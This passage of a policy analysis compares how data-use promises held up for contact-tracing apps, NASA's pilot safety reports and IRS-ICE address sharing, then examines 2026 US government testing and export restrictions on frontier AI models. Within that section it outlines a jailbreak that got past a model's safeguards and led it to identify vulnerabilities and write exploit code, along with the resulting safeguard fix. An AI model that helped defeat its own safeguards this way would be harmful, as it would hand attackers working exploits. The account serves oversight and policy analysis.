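The companies can also change the design. In the first version, described in Google's *Contact Tracing Cryptography Specification*, each phone calculated its daily keys from one permanent key. Anyone who extracted that key could have recalculated the phone's codes for any day. A revision dated 23 April 2020 replaced it with independent random keys, partly because the permanent key exposed users to attackers with direct access to a phone (InfoQ, 2020). The change improved privacy, but the companies made it without a vote in any legislature, and they could weaken the design in the same way. Because the operating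 system controls how phones generate codes, a health ministry's app can't add a permanent identifier, but the companies that write the operating system could. In Google's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy*, they promised that only public health authorities would use the system, and only for Covid-19. Balakrishnan had made a similar promise, but Apple and Google's was safer, mainly because the existing design left so little data for police to request.

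Some protections can come only from law. An app's design cannot stop an employer from demanding that staff install it, and Australia made such demands a crime. Good design also cannot protect records that officials keep outside the app. Computer Weekly reported that, after an agreement between the health department and police chiefs, guidance in England allowed local authorities to tell police about people who appeared to be ignoring an instruction to isolate.

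Not holding the data is still the strongest protection in these four cases, as long as the original purpose doesn't require it. A government could apply the same idea to AI by having a developer run a hacking test on its own computers and report only the score. Officials would then have no copy of the model to use for anything else, but they would have to trust the developer to run the test properly.

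## Aviation safety reports and US tax records

Some contact-tracing apps could do without a central list of contacts, but aviation officials cannot learn from a pilot's mistake unless somebody reports it, and a tax office cannot work without names, addresses and incomes. The US government collects both kinds of information and promises, with some exceptions, not to use it against the people who supplied it. Pilots have reported their own mistakes under such a promise for 50 years. Taxpayers have had a similar promise for about as long, but in August 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gave immigration authorities the addresses of 47,289 people. An appeals court later found that the IRS had probably broken the law.

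### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline had already warned its own pilots about the danger. According to NASA's safety newsletter *CALLBACK*, no system existed for passing such a warning to pilots at other companies.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to collect these warnings, but it also fines pilots and suspends their licences. The FAA recognised that this "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA. It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots, to run the programme. The FAA agreed to pay for it and to offer pilots an incentive to report. The Aviation Safety Reporting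 System opened on 15 April 1976, and NASA still describes the system's sole intent as improving flight safety.

NASA acts here as an independent custodian, a body that holds sensitive information but has no power to punish or regulate those who supplied it. Its independence is limited because the FAA funds the work and both agencies answer to the president. According to an FAA circular, the two agencies operate under an agreement they signed in 1999, and a committee from the aviation community, including both agencies and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), advises NASA on running the system.

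### What happens to a report

An airline pilot who misreads an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet above her assigned altitude can fill in a NASA form describing what happened and why. Controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and ground staff can also file reports.

NASA staff first check whether a report concerns a crime or an accident. Under the FAA's *Business Rules* for the database, NASA forwards reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, and reports of accidents to the NTSB, which investigates crashes. NASA does not remove names before forwarding these reports.

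The pilot's altitude mistake is neither, so her report stays with NASA. Her name and contact details are on a separate strip of the form. An analyst may use them to call her with questions, and then NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it to her without keeping a copy. Air Facts Journal, a magazine for pilots, notes that NASA removes identifying details before it passes any information to the FAA. The FAA is not allowed to ask for anything that could reveal who was involved. NASA is not allowed to release it, and has little left to reveal after returning the strip. Fewer than 20 percent of reports enter the database.

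### What the FAA may not do

Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations, quoted in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, bars the FAA from using safety reports "or information derived therefrom" in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents and crimes. Without the words about derived information, an investigator could read a report, ask the airline for the flight data it mentioned, and bring a case based on that data alone.

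The FAA can still punish the pilot using evidence it found elsewhere, such as a radar record of her climb. The incentive to report comes from a separate policy, under which the FAA waives the penalty if the pilot meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
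- She can prove that she filed a report within 10 days, which is why NASA returns the strip.

The FAA may still put the violation on the record of a pilot who receives the waiver, but it does not fine her or suspend her licence. A pilot who broke a rule deliberately gets no waiver, though the FAA cannot use the report against him unless it concerns a crime or an accident. Filing may count in a pilot's favour even when the waiver does not apply. An earlier version of the FAA's circular, quoted in AVweb's *ASRS*, treated a report as a sign of "a constructive attitude".

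The system received about 11,000 reports a month in the first half of 2025, according to the *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from the ACSF, a foundation for charter airlines. Some of these reports are self-interested, since pilots often file to qualify for the waiver, as AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* acknowledges. But pilots and their lawyers would be unlikely to keep recommending the system if reports were reaching investigators, so the volume is fairly good evidence that the promise has held.

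The number of reports is much weaker evidence that the system makes flying safer. A rise could mean more mistakes or more willingness to admit them. Nobody can count the crashes that the system's warnings prevented, and flying has become safer since 1976 for many other reasons, though one supporter quoted by AOPA calls the system among the most effective tools for spotting safety trends before they cause accidents. The railway regulator evidently thought the model worth copying, since NASA also serves as the independent third party for confidential reports from railway workers, according to a NASA filing to the White House budget office.

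### Tax privacy after Watergate

Until 1976 US tax returns were legally public records, but the executive branch controlled access to them. President Nixon's White House tried to harass people on its "enemies list", and after the Watergate scandal Congress rewrote section 6103 of the tax code. Returns and the information in them became confidential by default, and only Congress could make exceptions. A Senate committee wrote that tax information deserved essentially the same privacy as papers kept at home.

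Congress has made many exceptions, which now span 13 lettered subsections. Several concern non-tax crimes. Investigators can obtain a person's full return with a judge's order, and they can get a separate order to locate a fugitive. Without an order, they can request only information that the taxpayer did not supply, such as a bank's report of the interest it paid. In 1978 Congress added that, for this last exception, a taxpayer's identity does not count as information the taxpayer supplied. The tax code defines identity to include the mailing address, so investigators can request that without an order too.

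That exception, section 6103(i)(2), requires a written request from the head of an agency or another listed official. The request must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the criminal law at issue and the specific reasons the information may be relevant. The IRS may release the information only to staff who are "personally and directly engaged" in the case, and they may use it only for that case.

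The IRS long interpreted the exception as allowing it to share an address only alongside other information. In 2017 it told The Washington Post that it was not authorised to share tax data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people in the country illegally. In 2025 its staff manual still read "requests for addresses only are invalid".

### The agreement of April 2025

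ICE asked the IRS for data three times in 2025. The table is based on *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that draws on the agencies' internal emails.

| Date of request | People | What ICE wanted | IRS response |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | About 700,000 | Addresses, social security numbers, relatives and internet data | Refused |
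| Mid-June | Over 7 million | Data on its "full alien population" | Refused |
| 27 June | About 1.28 million | Last known addresses | Released 47,289 addresses on 7 August |

After the first refusal, the IRS and ICE's parent department signed an agreement on 7 April. It relied on a federal law that makes it a crime to stay in the country more than 90 days after a final removal order. ICE would send the details of people under investigation for this crime, and the IRS would check that each request was valid and reply with the person's last known address. The IRS thus abandoned its view that it could not release addresses on their own.

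The mid-June request met few of the agreement's conditions. An ICE official wrote that "the primary goal" was "to enrich" ICE's data with recent addresses. IRS officials replied that the request lacked a letter from the head of ICE, specific reasons, adequate details of the staff involved, and an assurance that those staff would use the data only for criminal cases.

ICE asked again within a week. The official in charge of the IRS's legal review had told colleagues not to send any data until he approved. Treasury officials, who oversee the IRS, told the staff to ask someone else, who approved the request the same day. Several IRS officials quit over the agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026).

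The IRS found matches for about 3.7 percent of the people on the list. Of the people whose addresses it released, it matched 42,695, or 90 percent, by name and taxpayer number alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). For these people, the software checked only that the address field ICE had filled in contained a five- or nine-digit number, which did not have to be a real postcode. The IRS admitted in February 2026 that some of the entries contained phrases such as "Unknown Address".

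The district judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, concluded that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times". That figure counts unchecked addresses, most of which may have been adequate. The IRS estimated that fewer than 5 percent of the released records, or at most about 2,400, had an incomplete or insufficient address from ICE. But the check ensures that an agency can reach tax records only for people it has already specifically identified, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*.

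ICE also named a single employee as personally and directly engaged in all 1.28 million cases. At one minute per case, the work would have taken that person more than ten years full-time.

### The government's argument and the rulings

The government's best argument came from the text of the exception. The exception covers all information except what the taxpayer supplied, and Congress specified that an address does not count as taxpayer-supplied. Nothing in the text requires an agency to request other information along with the address. The exception applies to immigration crimes as much as to any other non-tax crime, and staying after a final removal order can be a federal crime. If a request meets every condition, the IRS must release the information.

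The federal appeals court in Washington accepted this reading in February 2026, in immigrant groups' challenge to the agreement itself. Edwards (2026), in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, wrote for three judges that the text was "crystal clear". The groups had argued that it would be absurd to require an agency to have an address before requesting one. Edwards replied that the agency might have an old address and want the current one.

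The groups also cited a 1982 congressional report that supported the IRS's old reading. The government cited a 1981 Senate report, which assumed that officials could already use the exception to find people breaking the military draft law. The court considered the legislative history too unclear to override the text. It gave little weight to the IRS manual, which has no legal force, and noted that the agency had wavered on the question in its internal memos.

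The IRS then shared data with ICE, which the government had more trouble defending. When asked how one employee could be engaged in so many cases, the government's lawyers argued that an investigation could start "with a high-level view of agency data". Judge Kollar-Kotelly rejected this argument in November 2025, ruling that the law does not allow the IRS to send data to someone who merely passes it on. She barred the IRS from sharing more data with ICE under the exception unless it strictly followed the law.

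On 8 September 2026 the appeals court upheld her order. It found that the IRS's procedure probably broke the law by not requiring ICE to supply an address and by not limiting the data to people working on each case. When the government complained that the order would hinder criminal investigations, the judges called that "a gripe with Congress, not the court", according to Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* (2026).

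The two appeal rulings can be reconciled because one concerned the agreement as written and the other concerned what the IRS did. Judge Patricia Millett joined both. At the second hearing, government lawyers argued that there was no policy for the court to review. Millett pointed to the IRS's sworn account of its procedure and called it the "rubber meets the road document", according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*.

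Kollar-Kotelly's order did not bind ICE, which was not a party to the case and already had the addresses. On 5 February 2026, in a third case, a judge in Massachusetts barred ICE and its parent department from viewing or using the addresses, which the IRS had sent six months earlier. The government appealed, and at a hearing in October the judges repeatedly suggested that its reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

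All these orders are preliminary, and none rules out using tax records to find people suspected of immigration crimes. ICE could still lawfully request a person's address if it supplied an address it already had and named the agents actually working on the case. Doing this for a million people would be very slow, though it would be practical for a single suspect.

### Why one barrier held better than the other

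The strength of the law does not explain the difference. Section 6103 is an act of Congress with criminal penalties for officials who wilfully break it. The pilots' protection rests on a regulation and a policy that the FAA wrote and could change without asking Congress.

A better explanation is who holds the information and in what form. An FAA investigator who wanted to know which pilot had filed a report would have to ask NASA, which no longer has the name. The IRS has to keep names and addresses to collect tax. It is also part of the Treasury, whose officials could send a request to a different reviewer when the first one held it up. NASA's managers might give way to similar pressure from the White House, but they would have far less to hand over. This protection would be harder to copy in AI testing because so few companies build frontier models that readers could often guess whose model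 an anonymous report described.

The exceptions also differ. NASA's system has two, and both depend on what happened during the flight, so a pilot can usually tell beforehand whether a report will be protected. The tax exception depends on why another agency wants the information, which a taxpayer can't foresee when filing a return. It also doesn't limit how many people a request can cover. Eurodac's rules require every police search to relate to a specific case, but section 6103(i)(2) has no such requirement, so the judges had to rely mainly on its requirements that a request include an address and that the staff involved be engaged in each case. Congress wrote those conditions in the 1970s, when officials handled requests individually, and software later let the IRS process more than a million at once.

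Exceptions like this let an agency change how it uses information without a vote in Congress, by reinterpreting existing wording. The IRS changed its practice in six months, which is faster than the usual creep, but the change fits Koops's definition in another way because, as Kollar-Kotelly found, the IRS neither acknowledged nor explained the departure from its old policy. The public learned of the signed agreement from a court filing. The exceptions for pilots' reports could also widen. If Congress made more flying mistakes crimes, the FAA could use more of the reports without changing its own rule.

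Pilots can also stop reporting, and the FAA would soon notice because it depends on the reports. The law requires people to file tax returns. Some immigrants may stop filing anyway. The Center for Taxpayer Rights, a charity that helps people on low incomes with their taxes, told the court that interest in its services had fallen significantly. But any lost revenue would hurt the Treasury, while ICE would keep the addresses. An agency has a weak incentive to keep a promise if it gains from breaking it and bears little of the harm.

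Courts can partly make up for this if someone can sue. A pilot facing a suspension knows about it and can object that the FAA used her report. A taxpayer whose address went to ICE might find out only when agents arrived, so organisations had to sue on taxpayers' behalf. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error* (2026) reported the IRS's argument that the Center for Taxpayer Rights had not shown that the agreement harmed its core work. The appeals court disagreed and let the case proceed, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

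Timing was a greater obstacle. The immigrant groups sued in March 2025 based on newspaper reports, before the agencies had signed anything, and lost because the agreement looked lawful as written. The Center for Taxpayer Rights won its order by showing how the IRS had carried out the agreement, but by then ICE had held the addresses for more than three months.

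## Voluntary cyber tests and government control of model releases in the United States

American AI developers can legally refuse to let the government test their models. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 invites them to submit new models for classified tests of hacking ability, and states that it creates no mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its separate power over exports to bar foreigners from accessing two of Anthropic's models, and the company took both offline. Officials then asked OpenAI to limit a release, and later asked both companies to keep new models from British government testers. These restrictions lasted weeks, but the framework for the voluntary tests was still secret in mid-October.

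### What the executive order provides

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability, set the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model, and design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. The agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

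A company developing a powerful model can ask the government whether the model is covered. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, but Trump rejected it out of concern that it would stifle innovation, according to *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the administration.

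The order does not state what officials may do with a model during those 30 days. Most commentators describe the period as a review, but the NSA director decides whether a model is covered before the access begins, so the access must serve some other purpose. The order's only limit on use is the word "use" in a list of conditions on the government's access, alongside secrecy, computer security, insider threats and the developer's intellectual property. The framework has to supply the details, and the limit could be a ban on everything except testing or something much weaker. By contrast, the rule that protects pilots' safety reports names the use it forbids and also covers information derived from the reports. The order leaves open whether any limit would extend to a model's test scores, its answers or the flaws it finds in other people's software.

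Section 3(c) of the executive order provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This is narrower than a promise not to restrict releases, because it only stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority, and section 5 preserves all of agencies' powers under other laws. Singapore's promise about contact-tracing data failed because it didn't exclude an older police power, and the order similarly left export-control law in place.

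Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order against the government. If officials kept a model for 40 days, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order, though it might have a claim under a contract or another law.

Commentators disagreed about how much the disclaimer mattered. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licence this way, because the order cites no statute that would support one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* pointed out that the same section creates the government test that a mandatory scheme would need to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Neither anticipated the statute that the Commerce Department later used.

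### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic had alarmed officials in April by announcing that its Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws to be released widely. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that use it to defend software.

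On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

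Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item, and takes effect without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

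The letter may have gone further than the law allows. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. But a Fable 5 user only sends prompts and receives replies, without seeing the model's weights or code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department decided in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. Officials could answer that a foreign laboratory might send the model a huge number of prompts and train a copy on the replies. The essay responds that programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat sharing the finished program as this kind of export. The essay also calls it odd that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China but barred all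 foreigners.

Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible on its face, though he wrote before the letter became public. He noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. At least one company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew it.

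A tip from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly prompted the letter. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials, according to Sy and Hudgins of PBS News Hour. The letter did not result from the new testing scheme. The agencies had until the start of August to build the tests, and the Brennan Center observed that they could not have introduced them by 12 June.

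Amazon reported a security problem and the government made a security decision, so this was not function creep in the sense of officials reusing test results for a new purpose. But the episode shows that a voluntary scheme gives developers little assurance if officials also hold a compulsory power that the scheme does not limit.

### How strong was the security case?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser quoted by Rozenshtein, gives the fullest public account of the government's reasons. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic demonstrated a way to bypass the model's safeguards (a jailbreak) that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

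There is a reasonable argument for acting fast in such a case. Attackers could use a model that finds software flaws as soon as they got past its safeguards, whereas defenders need time to write and install patches. Officials who waited for a complete evaluation might act too late. Anthropic accepted part of this argument, since it had held back the original Mythos for the same reason. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued earlier in June that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, provided outside assessors had examined them and there were protections against favouritism.

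Anthropic disputed the facts. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's technique had led the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

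Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake, so its own tests are not neutral evidence. But Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those other public models present. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the order had a factual basis, according to an Associated Press report carried in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). The government has published little about what Amazon found, so outsiders can't check whether officials knew of something worse.

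On the public evidence, the order looks out of proportion to the finding. If attackers could get the same help from other models, taking Fable 5 away from foreigners did little to stop them, and the order's wording did not cover American criminals. A single demonstrated jailbreak is a good reason to fix a safeguard, but withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users requires further evidence about how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do.

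Nobody had an agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could discover it.

According to the company, Amazon's technique would do badly on at least the first of these. Someone would still have to decide what score on such a scale justifies a ban.

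The government did get a fix from Anthropic, which trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) and reported that it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work than before.

### How each restriction ended

| Restriction | Form | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 closed to foreign nationals | Binding export order | 12 June | Order withdrawn 30 June; public access back 1 July |
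| Mythos 5 closed to foreign nationals | Binding export order | 12 June | Access for some US organisations approved 26 June; order withdrawn 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol limited to about 20 customers | Request to OpenAI | 26 June | General release 9 July |
| New models kept from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them | Request to OpenAI and Anthropic | Reported 24 September | Reversal reported 11 October |

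The export order ended in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it had made "significant progress" and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of the risk that they would end up in the wrong hands. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that a licence was "no longer required". According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, so its results probably influenced his decision, but neither he nor Anthropic has confirmed that.

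Foreign organisations did not immediately get Mythos 5 back. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about giving it to more American and foreign partners, even though no licence requirement remained. On 9 July Quartz (2026) reported that access was still limited to a narrow set of American organisations. Mythos 5.1, released later in the year, also went only to organisations in the United States. Anthropic may have had its own reasons for caution, but its statements suggest it was also waiting for officials to agree.

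OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 Sol before its planned launch. At their request, but without a legal order, it first released the model to a small group of customers on 26 June. The Associated Press reported that the administration had approved these customers, about 20 in all. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which might mean only that officials saw the list. If officials chose who could use a commercial product, they had much more power than if they were only told who the customers were.

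OpenAI complied but objected to the arrangement as a "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company also reported that Sol did not cross the most serious cyber threshold in its safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI conceded that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

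Federal agencies evaluated Sol while the limit was in place. CAISI, whose public reports the White House had curbed that month, did most of the work, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, dealt with the treasury secretary, the National Cyber Director and Lutnick. Once the administration agreed, OpenAI released the model to everyone. Altman called the process a "collaborative back and forth", which was more favourable than the company's statement two weeks earlier.

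The GPT-5.6 case is closer to function creep than the export order is. CAISI had tested models under voluntary arrangements to inform developers and the government. With GPT-5.6, the developer held back the model until the tests were over and officials were satisfied. The administration never announced that CAISI's evaluations would be used this way, and the June order gives the Commerce Department only a consultative role in the new scheme.

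### The framework nobody published

On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that officials went through the text with a group of companies the next day and that those companies agreed to the arrangement. The White House did not plan to publish the framework. The tests and thresholds are classified, but The Next Web noted that the framework itself is not.

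Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, few employees could use them, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

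If this summary is accurate, the scheme had already widened from the "advanced cyber capabilities" in the June order to "national security risks", which could include biology, weapons design or military planning. OpenAI's experience also suggests a wider scope, since Sol's abilities in biology and coding had drawn scrutiny too. There may be good reasons to test for these things, but the change does not appear in any published decision, and the summary may be worded more loosely than the framework.

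The access logs could be a useful safeguard, depending on what they record. The FBI's experience showed that logs can miss the most important activity, and a list of names and times would not show whether someone was testing a model or using it operationally.

Some of this secrecy is defensible, because publishing the test questions could spoil them and foreign governments could learn which attacks worry American officials. But those reasons don't justify hiding the rules on who may use a borrowed model and for what. A company left out of the meetings also can't tell whether its next model might be covered or what it would be agreeing to.

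Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, filed a request and a lawsuit under the freedom-of-information law. The government responded quickly with 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the pages revealed the AI evaluation framework only "very partly". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Licensing System*.

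### The request to keep models from British testers

The UK AI Security Institute had tested leading American models before release for years, under voluntary agreements with the companies. In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By then, Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

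A senior administration official gave two reasons. The United States wanted to secure its own systems before its partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies". The first reason has merit, because every additional copy of a powerful hacking model is another chance for someone to steal it or use it early. The official also claimed that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That appears to conflict with Anthropic's statement of 12 June, which lists the British institute among those who had tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, so the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

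The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give the institute early access, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment. Neither the request nor its reversal appears to have involved any public document, so a later official could repeat the request just as easily.

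The dispute matters for test quality as well as for diplomacy. If the NSA or CAISI misjudged a model, British testers working separately would be among the few people able to notice before its release. The request would have made them wait until the American agencies had reached conclusions.

### Has voluntary testing become licensing?

Critics on both left and right think the United States now has a de facto licensing system for AI models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the steps taken together amount to a licence, although no single step created one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June by the free-market Foundation for American Innovation, concludes that events have confirmed its author's prediction of this outcome, made when Trump signed the order.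 Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that political appointees were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law or oversight.

Their main concern is favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines the White House secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while excluding the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but without published criteria for trusted partners or a public list of them, outsiders would struggle to find out if it did. The centre accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and court review. It counts the FRONTIER Act among the early attempts at such a law.

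The administration's defenders can point out that no company has permanently lost the right to release a model. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks and GPT-5.6 Sol was restricted for 13 days, both shorter than the 30 days the June order allows. OpenAI could also have lawfully ignored the request, which would not be true of a licensing requirement.

The value of that freedom depends on what happens to a company that uses it. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and the export order followed. The Center for American Progress is "certain" that OpenAI took note. This is plausible, since OpenAI accepted its own restriction exactly two weeks later, but there is no public record of a threat. OpenAI said it accepted because cooperating was the best route to a general release.

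The claim that the government was punishing Anthropic is also an inference. The company had been fighting the Pentagon since early 2026 over limits on military uses of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to drop the company. But the administration's allies denied any connection, and officials restricted OpenAI soon afterwards, which suggests a wider concern about hacking. Still, OpenAI received only a request, while Anthropic received a binding order.

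By October the government was making broader arrangements with the industry. The White House had set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out an agreement with six frontier developers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). On 9 October the task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. A week later, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had started work. The word "must" is stronger than any in the description of the voluntary framework, but the reports do not identify a law that imposes the requirement.

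### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computer networks, and one of its directorates helps defend American networks. Under the June order, the agency helps write the tests and set the threshold, and its director then decides which models are covered.

This gives the agency an interest in the outcome. A model that can find unknown flaws in common software would be valuable to the agency's own hackers, especially in the weeks before anyone outside the developer has it. Setting the threshold low would bring in more models. When a model finds a flaw during a test, the agency also has to choose whether to report it so that the software's maker can fix it, or keep it secret and exploit it. The order creates a clearinghouse, which the NSA helps to form, to find flaws and distribute patches, but does not require testers to send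 the clearinghouse the flaws they discover with a borrowed model.

There are nevertheless good reasons to involve the NSA. Few other agencies could judge whether an attack devised by a model would work on a well-defended target, and testing an unreleased model requires secure facilities, which the NSA already has. The alternatives within government are weak. The administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center, which also argues that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead the work.

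The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) mainly addresses the risk of mistakes. When the same official helps to set a standard and then applies it without an outside check, nobody with the right expertise is placed to catch an error. The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and experienced staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

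Outside assessors could well improve the measurements. They might notice that a test rewards a narrow trick, or that a threshold is too low to indicate real danger. They would do less to prevent a change of purpose. Although independent of developers, they would not be independent of the government, because the research centres' main customer is the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA. They also would not control what the NSA did with a model once it had one. NASA can protect pilots' reports partly because it has no reason to use them to punish anyone, whereas the NSA could directly use a model that is good at hacking.

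### Could officials use a borrowed model to hack?

Public accounts of these episodes describe no case in which officials reused the tests, the results or a borrowed model for offensive hacking. This is weak reassurance, because the tests are classified, the framework is unpublished and any logs are internal. A critic quoted by the AI Now Institute warned that the government might use harmful capabilities that companies are building or testing.

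Whether a developer could detect such use depends on where the model runs. The developer can see what officials ask the model to do if they access it through the developer's own servers, but probably can't if the weights are stored on a classified government network. The reported plan to keep models in high-security environments is consistent with either arrangement.

Some of the cooperation now goes beyond testing. On the day the export controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, a large allocation of computing power for "testing and research", and teams to work on "shared government priorities". The company described these commitments as extending nearly two years of collaboration, and no public document makes them a condition for lifting the controls. The work could easily be defensive research, but "shared government priorities" is a broad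 phrase, and an official who wanted help with an offensive project could argue that it qualified.

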